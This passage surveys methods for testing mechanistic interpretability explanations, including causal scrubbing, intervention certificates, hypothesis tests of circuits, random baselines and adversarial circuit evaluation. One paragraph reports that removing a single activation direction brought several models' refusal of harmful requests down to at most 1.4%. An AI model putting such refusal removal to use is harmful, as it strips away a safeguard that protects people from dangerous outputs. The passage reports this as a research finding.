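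For larger networks, researchers usually settle for interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. If the network and the explanation are deterministic and the distinguisher can repeat the swap in the network, its best advantage on a random swap is 1 minus this accuracy. A distinguisher that chooses its own swaps can do better, because it can look for one that makes the outputs differ. Geiger and colleagues mention a measure that fits this case, which takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of the average.

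In a trained network, a concept such as "the first pair matches" is usually spread over many units that also carry other information. One method therefore learns a rotation of the activations, so that each part of the explanation corresponds to a few directions instead of a few units. With this method, researchers found the same two-part algorithm in a network that had learned the shape task by training. But the test becomes weaker as the map between the network and the explanation becomes more flexible. If the map could be any function, it could do the task's computation itself, so a claim that an explanation is valid should state which maps are allowed.

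The same kind of test works on a real language model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might directly associate Dallas with Austin. Both explanations predict "Austin". The researchers suppressed the internal features that represent Texas and activated features that represent California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". An explanation with only the direct association would still predict "Austin", because it has no Texas step. The two-step explanation is also incomplete, because the researchers found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well. An explanation that included both routes would have to predict how strong a change to the Texas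 features must be before the answer changes.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether a change has the predicted effect. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead simultaneously makes every change that should have no effect if the explanation is correct, and checks whether the network still performs as well.

The method starts from a hypothesis, which consists of three things:

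- a graph G of the network's computation;
- a simpler graph I, which is the proposed interpretation;
- a correspondence that assigns each node of I to a node of G and preserves the connections between them.

In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers, and the network has to compute whether either of the first two is above 3. According to the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the results, and neither node C nor the third number matters.

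This hypothesis allows two kinds of replacement. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so swapping A's activation on one for its activation on the other should make no difference. C's activation can come from any input at all. The algorithm makes both kinds of replacement as it works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".
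2. For D, draw a new input on which the interpretation of D has the same value, such as (1, 9, 2), where one of the first two numbers is also above 3.
3. For A, draw another input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (2, 5, 8). For B, draw one that agrees with it on the second number, such as (0, 7, 1).
4. Wherever a node receives something that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, take it from a random input. All the unimportant inputs to one node come from the same random draw.
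5. Run the nodes on these borrowed values, and compute the loss (the measure of error) against the right answer for the original reference input.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the loss.

In this run, A receives 2 as the first number, B receives 7 as the second number, and everything else is random. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "yes".

The usual score is the fraction of the loss recovered:

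(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss).

The shuffled loss is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the original.

Redwood replaces activations with ones from other inputs, rather than zeros, because the hypothesis concerns the information that an activation carries. Setting activations to zero can break a network or hide a part that matters. An appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a network with a backup module that takes over when the main module outputs zero. Setting the main module's output to zero would make that module look useless. Replacing it with the module's output on a different input would not trigger the backup, so performance would fall, showing that the module matters.

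Redwood tested the method on two small transformers. The first classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Hypotheses about which attention heads perform which checks recovered 84% and 88% of the loss, but a more specific hypothesis that combined them recovered only 72%. Testing the combined hypothesis used as many as 51 different inputs in a single run. The second test was of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, they make the model more likely to predict B. The standard account of these heads recovered only 35% of the loss. When the researchers revised it to let the heads compare three tokens in a row instead of one and added several other paths, it recovered 86%.

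A score of 72% is hard to interpret. The algorithm makes only replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is exactly right, yet researchers accept hypotheses with imperfect scores, which Redwood describes as an inconsistency. One of the method's authors later wrote in the comments that they had been wrong to think they could interpret these numbers, and that low scores were part of why the team stopped working on interpretability. A tolerance for a distinguisher's advantage would have a clearer meaning because, unlike a percentage of loss recovered, it limits how often a user's verdict can change.

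### What causal scrubbing misses

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings they already knew. One program adds four digits in a fixed order. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each ordering of the digits. All 24 give the same total, so a test of outputs alone can't separate them, but scrubbing detected differences in their intermediate sums. The correct hypothesis had a loss of zero, as did the one that swapped only the first two digits, because that swap leaves every intermediate sum unchanged. The loss rose with the number of intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong.

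Scrubbing can't test how the network computes the output of a single node in the hypothesis. If one node stands for "sorts the list", scrubbing can't show whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort, because both produce the same sorted list. Distinguishing them requires breaking the node into the steps of one algorithm. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they allow the same swaps.

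A more serious problem is that errors can cancel in the average. Suppose the inputs are the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, equally often, and the right answer is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The network returns the first bit, so it is wrong on 01 and 11 and has an average error of 0.5. The hypothesis is that the network returns the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, so the network's answer becomes a coin flip. The average error is still 0.5, so the false hypothesis appears correct.

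The same thing can happen when a network performs much better than chance. In another example from Scheurer and colleagues, the network should add several digits and a last number that is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces 1 with −1 a quarter of the time, which makes the answer correct, and −1 with 1 another quarter of the time, which makes it 4 too high. The rest of the time the error stays at 2, so the average error is still 2, and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

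In both examples, a distinguisher that gets both the input and the answer would detect the mistake. For the two-bit network, it can output 1 when the answer equals the first bit. The answer always equals the first bit in the original network and does so half the time in the scrubbed one, so the advantage is 0.5. For the sum, it can check whether the answer is exactly 2 too high, which also gives an advantage of 0.5.

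Redwood compared average losses because comparing outputs input by input would require the hypothesis to account for any noise in the network's errors. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing of interest, would then need a detailed explanation. An explanation can ignore the noise if it only needs to show why a model has a low loss, but it has to account for the noise if someone will act on the model's individual answers.

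A false hypothesis can even make the scrubbed network score higher than the original. The appendix describes a game in which a network has to guess one bit that it can't compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. In either mode, "I don't know" earns nothing. The network guesses in easy mode and says "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points if the modes are equally common. The false hypothesis is that the network gives the correct answer in hard mode. To scrub a hard case, the algorithm replaces the input with another that has the same answer under the hypothesis. Half the time, the replacement is an easy case in which the network guesses that bit. Because the algorithm used the correct answer to choose the replacement, the scrubbed network then gets the hard case right, and the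 average rises to about 2.6 points. A gain this large would look suspicious on its own, but a smaller one could hide a loss caused by another mistake in the hypothesis.

### Choosing the worst permitted swaps

Commenters on the post by Scheurer and colleagues, including people who worked on causal scrubbing, discussed a remedy. The test would choose the swaps that raise the error most, rather than choosing at random among those the hypothesis permits. In the two-bit example, the hypothesis permits swapping 00 with 10 because they have the same second bit. The network is right on both, and swapping them makes it wrong on both. An adversary can make this swap and leave 01 and 11 alone, since the network is already wrong on them, which raises the average error from 0.5 to 1.

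The appendix describes a related scheme in which the adversary adds claims to the hypothesis, leaving only the swaps that both the original hypothesis and the added claims allow. Here the adversary could add the claim that 01 and 11 differ in some way that matters. Random swaps between 00 and 10 remain, and the average error becomes 0.75. A change this large shows that the original hypothesis left something out.

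The adversary is a distinguisher that can intervene inside the network. It chooses a swap that should not change the output if the hypothesis is true, then reports whether the output changed. The hypothesis passes if every adversary in the chosen class has an advantage of at most ε. With the pair 00 and 10, an adversary gets an advantage of 1 from a single query.

A co-author of the pitfalls post thought this version would catch both of the post's examples, but noted that a worst case may give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. Finding damaging swaps can also be hard. Redwood suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false hypothesis, and it has no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide the network's computation into incompatible steps.

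Some bad hypotheses pass even with an adversary. If every node of the interpretation contains the whole input, no two different inputs are equivalent, so the hypothesis permits no swaps and causal scrubbing can't reject it. Interchange interventions can, because they also make changes that should alter the output. But if researchers compare only outputs, an explanation can include invented parts that never affect the output and still get a perfect score. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, conclude that each of the three approaches accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Anyone who claims that an explanation survives intervention therefore has to state which interventions are allowed and what the distinguisher sees afterwards.

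### How many interventions a claim needs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, study how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. Each claim is that some quantity is above or below a threshold. In each experiment, the experimenter can prepare a state, intervene, and record some of the units. A certificate is a rule for deciding when to stop experimenting and assert the claim. The probability that following the rule leads to a false assertion must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism is.

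The cost depends on an information distance, D*. Let θ be the network's true mechanism and θ′ any mechanism that would make the claim false. The experimenter spends a fraction wₐ of the trials on each type of experiment a. Then

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KLₐ(θ, θ′) ],

where KLₐ(θ, θ′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results that θ and θ′ would produce in experiment a. It measures the average evidence per trial in favour of θ over θ′. The experimenter divides the trials as well as possible, and D* is the evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out.

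If D* is zero, a certificate can assert the claim with probability at most α, however many trials it uses. Some false alternative then produces the same results under every permitted experiment, or results as close to the same as we like, so a distinguisher with unlimited computing power would be no better off. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs on average at least

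log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 means at least 300 trials. He and colleagues also describe a procedure that approaches this minimum as α shrinks, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism in advance. It compares how well a fixed mixture of possible mechanisms predicts the data with how well the best false alternative does, and stops when the ratio reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05, that means odds of 20 to 1.

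Their clearest example is a pair of networks that behave identically at one delay, two steps after the input. The first is recurrent, and each of its four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, with a reliability between 78% and 85%. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it about 70% of the time. The input is the starting state of the first unit. The output is the state of the first unit in the recurrent network and of the third unit in the chain.

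Writing "on" as −1 and "off" as 1 shows why they match, because checking for an odd number then becomes multiplication. After two steps in the recurrent network, the starting state of every unit except the first appears in the product an even number of times and cancels out, leaving the input multiplied by the random errors of all four units. Each unit's fidelity, the average effect of its errors, is twice its reliability minus one, and the four values multiply to 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155. The two copying steps in the chain give 0.394 × 0.394, which is also about 0.155. In both networks, the output therefore equals the input with probability 57.8%, whatever state the other units start in.

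The networks still differ in integrated information, which one theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system works as a whole. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has none. D* is zero for experiments that set the input and read the output at this delay, so they can never certify that the recurrent network is integrated. Recording one internal unit after the first step reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches them in about four trials. The output distributions match at this delay but differ after one step or three.

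A distinguisher that can intervene may succeed where one that only records some of the units cannot, even with unlimited data. He and colleagues also study five-unit networks of this kind with two units that the experimenter can't record. Recordings of the other three, however long, depend only on the product of the hidden units' fidelities, so fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 look the same as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen state, just once per trial, distinguishes the two cases.

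### Circuits in networks that perform equally well

He and his colleagues then applied the theory to circuits. They trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units to report whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 give the correct answer for all 64 six-bit strings. To find out which units store whether the number of ones so far is odd, they ran a network on the first three bits of a string, replaced the activations of some units with those from a different three-bit beginning, and then fed in the last three bits. The swap succeeds if the network's answer is correct for the second beginning followed by those last three bits. They calculated the exact success rate for every set of units.

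The smallest set with a success rate above 90% contained two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in one. The size also differed among six versions of GPT-2 small, all at least 98.9% accurate at working out who receives something in a sentence. The original needed three attention heads, while the other five, trained from different random seeds, needed two each.

The number of swaps needed to certify such a claim depends mainly on how far the best set's success rate lies above the threshold. With a threshold of 90% and α = 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of about 80 swaps on average for a set that succeeds 97% of the time, but about 5,200 for one that succeeds 91% of the time. Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of swaps. Even a clearly true claim can need many swaps if the success rate is close to the threshold, because a tiny change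 in that rate could change the size of the smallest circuit from two to three.

Researchers commonly try many candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report whether the best one meets the threshold. This favours sets that scored well on that batch by chance. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this shortcut led to a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Using the certificates never led to this error in 3,600 audits of false claims in the GPT-2 models.

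In their main experiment, He and colleagues audited seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks (the sentence task, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions). Each claim had the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds more than a fraction τ of the time". The researchers used a search to find candidate sets of heads, and recorded the claims and the resources they expected each to require before the audit. They then drew new prompts and performed real swaps until the certificate stopped or the budget ran out.

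They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 swaps for each. The number of swaps fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. All three failures came from the smallest model at a threshold of 98%. The sets that the audit tried most often had success rates of about 98.04% to 98.10%, and the limit of 200,000 swaps per claim was too low to distinguish those rates from 98%. If the true rate were 98.07%, distinguishing it from 98% would take at least about 240,000 swaps on average. The failures are therefore not evidence that the claims were false.

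Showing that no smaller set works takes much more computation, because the audit has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in one model took between about 110,000 and 330,000 swaps. Together, the two kinds of claim established the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For naming capitals, the circuit had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

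The method also works for directions in a network's activations. He and colleagues certified, with 120 to 200 trials per model, that more than 90% of harmful requests go unrefused when a single direction is removed. This figure includes requests the model would not have refused anyway. Five of the models refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests before the direction was removed, and at most 1.4% afterward.

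### What a certified claim asserts

A certified circuit claim means that at least one set of at most k heads passes the threshold. It applies to prompts from the same source and to one kind of swap, in which the heads' outputs at the last token come from another prompt. The 5% error limit applies to each claim separately, so a batch of 220 could include some false ones. He and colleagues also tested every certified set on new prompts, and all 220 exceeded their thresholds.

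A successful swap shows that information determining the answer passes through the heads in the set. Those heads may only pass the answer on after other parts of the network have computed it at earlier tokens. The claim leaves open whether other sets would also work and which algorithm the heads carry out. The result might also change with a different kind of intervention or with prompts in another style.

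The certificate also does not show that an explanation is indistinguishable from the network. Each swap produces one bit of evidence, which records whether the model prefers the answer that fits the second prompt to the one that fits the first. Like the faithfulness score, that bit leaves out the probabilities of all other words, which a distinguisher could use to tell the network from the simulator. To certify indistinguishability under intervention, researchers would need to bound the advantage of every test in a stated class, over every swap those tests are allowed to make.

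## Hypothesis tests of circuits compared with distinguishers

Researchers who evaluate circuits usually run one or a few statistical tests and report whether the circuit passed. They rarely try to bound the advantage of every test in a class. Each test they run is a distinguisher, so we can work out how much evidence a pass provides.

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the answers came from the target network, and either rejects it or doesn't. If we write 1 for "reject" and 0 for "don't reject", the test is a distinguisher. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects answers that did come from the network. Statisticians keep this rate at or below a limit, the level, which is often 0.05. The test's power is the probability that it rejects answers from the simulator. So

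advantage = |power − false-alarm rate|.

If no test in the class has an advantage above 0.05, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has a power of at most 0.10, so it fails to reject the simulator at least 90% of the time. In the example with two types of input, the distinguisher that counted 100 answers would reject the network about 1% of the time and the simulator about 97% of the time, so its advantage is 0.96.

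The tolerance and the test have to refer to the same number of answers. By the earlier bound of mε for m answers, a tolerance of 0.0005 per answer keeps the advantage of every 100-answer test at or below 0.05.

Indistinguishability is a claim about every test in a class, so one test that fails to reject is far from enough to establish it. If the test has a power of 0.10, it outputs 0 (fails to reject) on 90% of runs with the simulator and 95% of runs with the network, so a 0 is little evidence of which one was tested. Even a powerful test detects only the kind of difference it measures.

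### Three strict tests on six circuits

What appears to be the first systematic set of hypothesis tests for circuits comes from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested six circuits. Two belong to transformers that a compiler, Tracr, built from short programs. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes what proportion of the tokens are "x", so the correct circuits are known in advance. Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained models:

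- induction, which continues repeated text, in a two-layer transformer;
- docstring, which predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function, in a four-layer transformer;
- indirect object, which completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", in GPT-2 small;
- greater-than, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73, also in GPT-2 small.

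The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each input. For the indirect object, the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on about half of the inputs:

|Pr[circuit scores higher] − ½| < 0.1.

The independence test runs the model with the circuit removed. If the circuit does all the computation that determines the model's scores, the scores of the remainder should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence between the two sets, then shuffle one set many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.

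The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. It adds a random path, assumed to be irrelevant, then deletes one of the new edges and records how much the score changes. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times shows how much deleting an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. The null hypothesis for each real edge is that deleting it changes the score more than deleting at least 90% of the irrelevant ones. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, the circuit is not minimal.

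| Circuit | Inputs on which the circuit scores higher | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | none (scores are identical) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |

It is doubtful whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. Shi and colleagues report in the main text that it does, but in an appendix they say that only the induction and hard-coded circuits are minimal, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones. The two GPT-2 circuits clearly contain unnecessary edges, since Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with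 little effect on faithfulness.

### What counting wins leaves out

The hard-coded circuits perform identically to their models, but they would fail the equivalence test if its formula were applied literally, because they never score higher than the models. Shi and colleagues note that the test can't be applied to these circuits and count them as equivalent by design.

The test also ignores the size of each difference, so many small differences in the circuit's favor can offset equally many large ones against it. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.90 on every prompt, while the circuit gives it 0.91 on half of the prompts and 0.10 on the other half. The circuit scores higher on exactly half of the prompts, so the null hypothesis is true. But a distinguisher that outputs 1 when the name is right does so with probability 0.90 for the model and 0.505 for the circuit, an advantage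 of 0.395.

The equivalence test can also reject a circuit that is very hard to distinguish from its model. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 on every prompt, and a circuit gives it 0.8999 but otherwise matches the model. The circuit never scores higher than the model, so the test will reject it given enough data, although no distinguisher that sees one answer has an advantage above 0.0001. The failures of the four trained circuits therefore show that they usually do worse than their models, but not how easily anyone could tell a circuit from its model.

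### Which hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt

In all three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. A test rejects its null hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong, so a circuit can pass because the researchers collected too little data. For example, a circuit tested on six prompts would pass the equivalence test even if it scored lower than the model on all of them. If the circuit's true win rate were 0.6, the edge of the permitted range, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of 0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶, or about 0.051, just above the limit of 0.05. With 100 prompts, a circuit with a true win rate of 0.3 would still pass more than a third of the time.

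The minimality test has a related weakness. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of edges tested so that the chance of a false alarm doesn't grow with the number of tests. Here a false alarm means calling a necessary edge unnecessary, so the correction makes it easier for a circuit with many edges to pass.

The induction circuit's pass on the independence test is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its measured dependence was 0.001, the same rounded value as for the docstring and indirect-object circuits, which both failed. These values aren't strictly comparable between tasks, but the pass could reflect noisier data rather than a better circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

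Statisticians address this problem with equivalence testing, which takes as its null hypothesis that the difference is larger than the tolerance, so the researcher needs enough data to reject it. In practice, a confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the tolerance. Despite its name, the equivalence test of Shi and colleagues takes the opposite null hypothesis, that the difference is within the tolerance. Under the standard null hypothesis, six prompts could not have been enough, because showing that a win rate lies between 0.4 and 0.6 takes about 75 prompts even if the wins split exactly evenly.

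The same approach works for a distinguisher's advantage. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 for half of the network's answers and half of the simulator's. Researchers need about 540 answers from each source to conclude, at the usual 5% level, that its advantage is below 0.05. With fewer answers, they can't yet tell whether it is.

### Random circuits and random networks as baselines

Shi and colleagues also designed two more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random circuits instead of with the full model. In both, the null hypothesis is unfavourable to the circuit, so a circuit can't pass just because there is too little data.

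The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a given size. Each comparison used 100 random circuits, and a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits of 30% of the model's size. Larger random circuits are harder to beat partly because they are more likely to contain the whole candidate circuit.

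The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four trained circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Strangely, for both GPT-2 tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with ones from a corrupted input, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

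*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used the sufficiency test with a lower threshold of 80%. Its indirect-object circuit contained only 0.4% of the model's nodes, yet it beat random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size. The paper calls its circuits "80% more faithful" than random ones, but the 80% is the share of random circuits to beat, not the size of the improvement. The researchers also report repeating the sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits per comparison, beating all ten would not be significant at the 5% level, because a circuit that beats exactly 80% of random circuits would do so about 11% of the time.

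A different baseline applies the same interpretability method to a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, since many of them yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

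Its remedy is to apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

The paper tried this on probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is not significant at the 5% level if even one copy matches the real network. More copies would make the test less likely to miss real structure.

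The paper calls its remedy a very low bar, and neither kind of baseline can establish that an explanation is valid in the game's sense. The indirect-object circuit beats nearly all random circuits but fails the equivalence test. In the game, a valid explanation of a randomised network would not be a false finding. If a random network answers yes about half the time in no discernible pattern, "it flips a coin" may describe its behaviour correctly. Comparison with a randomised network can instead help show that an explanation has found something the network learned in training.

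### The worst inputs for three published circuits

Every test so far averages or counts over inputs, so a few bad failures may not affect the result. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such failures in the indirect-object, docstring and greater-than circuits. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the circuit's next-token distribution from the full model's, a measure that takes every possible token into account.

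Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran each circuit by activation patching. The original studies had matched the clean and corrupted inputs closely. In the indirect-object task, for instance, both sentences mentioned the same place and gift. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso evaluated matched inputs, but they also paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, regardless of the place or gift mentioned. They argue that this is fair because the published account of the circuit doesn't depend on those details.

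| Circuit | Corrupted inputs | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Indirect object | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst inputs look ordinary. In one matched pair, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob". Failures were especially common when the gift was a necklace or a kiss, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. When any corrupted input was allowed, seven of the ten worst docstring pairs used the same corrupted function. Its parameter names influenced the circuit's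 output, so the circuit often predicted "file" for functions with no such parameter. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases with any corrupted input.

For a single token, the bound by Cao and Vempala limits a distinguisher's advantage to √(KL/2). With matched inputs, the mean divergence of the greater-than circuit is 0.08, so no distinguisher that sees a random prompt and one token can have an advantage above 0.2. The bound is about 0.54 for the indirect-object circuit and about 0.83 for docstring, which rules out very little. A distinguisher that may choose its prompt can do much better. For example, it could submit the necklace prompt with the same corrupted input and output 1 if the answer is "Stephen".

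A random sample can bound a high percentile but not the worst case, because it can miss rare inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that with 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Their million mixed pairs reuse the same 2,000 inputs, so they suggest counting them as only 1,000 independent samples for this bound.

### How much circuits and their scores vary

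A circuit also depends on the data used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the bootstrap. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing from the original one with replacement, and used each one to find a circuit. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.56 across three tasks and three models. Rewording the prompts instead of resampling them gave an overlap of 0.80.

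Some of this variation comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of removing an edge varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With a fast approximation that many researchers use, the standard deviation rose above the mean for many edges. Wu and colleagues reduced the instability with a new approximation that gives more weight to the steps where an activation changes most as the input shifts from corrupted to clean. When they resampled the data, their circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the standard method.

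For the distinguishing game, unstable edges matter less than unstable behaviour, since two circuits with different edges can make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues also report a "circuit error", the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers. It averaged 0.44 under the bootstrap. If answers are deterministic, this is also the advantage of the equality test described earlier. A distinguisher with query access could therefore easily tell the typical circuit from its network, even if the researchers had estimated the circuit's score precisely.

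A circuit's faithfulness score varies with the test sample. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how far apart two scores for the same circuit can be when only the sample changes. The median difference was 5.6 percentage points, so a smaller difference between two circuits may be noise. In one case the difference was about 122 points because the denominator of the score was close to zero.

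Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting such variation routinely, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. This would expose fragile results, but it can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared circuits of equal size made by editing reference circuits with known mechanisms. Some edited circuits got better faithfulness scores than the reference but reproduced much less of the model's behaviour on new inputs, even when the score and the behavioural check used the same kind of ablation.

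### Confidence bounds that reverse the burden of proof

Among methods for testing circuits, the one in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) comes closest to equivalence testing. Researchers must specify a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The method then computes a lower confidence bound for the average score and certifies the explanation only if the bound reaches a threshold such as 0.90. If the budget runs out first, the result is "not certified". The certificates of He and colleagues, described earlier, also require the data to rule out lower scores.

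Ordinary confidence intervals assume that researchers fix the sample size in advance. If they check the results after every batch and stop when the figures look good, they will claim success too often. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check the results. In one construction, a hypothetical gambler starts with a separate stake of 1 for each possible average m and bets that the scores will differ from m on average. If m is the true average, the probability that its stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every m whose stake has reached 20.

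Asiaee tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were compressed versions of the network that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial was an interchange intervention on some of the retained units, with another image as the source input. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with 256 units agreed with the original on 99% of trials, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. A simpler bound that ignores how much the scores vary required 1,141 trials. When the chance of a swap was 50%, the same version agreed on only 69% of trials, and no version could be certified. This change in the intervention distribution raised the advantage in the game of a distinguisher that checks for equality from about 0.01 to about 0.31.

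Asiaee also certified circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For the 13-head circuit, Asiaee used 357 trials to certify that copying the heads' activations from the clean run into the corrupted one restores, on average, at least 95% of the normal difference between the two names' logits. Other researchers found that a circuit for the same task usually scores lower than the model and sometimes names the wrong person. The studies used different circuits and ablations, but both results could be true of a single circuit, because an average can be high despite rare bad failures and Asiaee's score caps recovery at 100%, which hides any overshoot. Asiaee says that a certificate doesn't show that the chosen score captures the mechanism.

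To certify indistinguishability, researchers would have to bound many advantages at once. Suppose they draw n inputs and collect one answer from the network and one from the simulator for each. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, they can estimate the advantages of N distinguishers to within t, all with 95% confidence, if

n ≥ 2 ln(40N) / t².

For one distinguisher and t = 0.05, this takes about 3,000 inputs. For all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, it takes about 560,000, fewer than 200 times as many. So the main obstacle is still finding the most successful distinguisher, not the amount of data.

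### Training a discriminator

The practical alternative to an exhaustive search is to train a neural network as the distinguisher, as the physicists did to test their surrogate. No published work seems to have trained a discriminator to tell a circuit or a replacement model from the full network, but *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models* (2017) describes a discriminator that learned to tell a model's email replies from human ones. The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time. The reply model was trained like the one behind Gmail's Smart Reply.

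If the two sources are equally common, a discriminator's advantage is twice its accuracy, minus 1. An accuracy of 62.5% therefore gives an advantage of 0.25, and the best distinguisher in the class must do at least as well. This refutes any claim of indistinguishability with a tolerance below 0.25. The discriminator's rankings also suggest that the reply model overused stock phrases, because they placed less common wording such as "Ya" above "Yes" and left "Thank you" out of the top replies.

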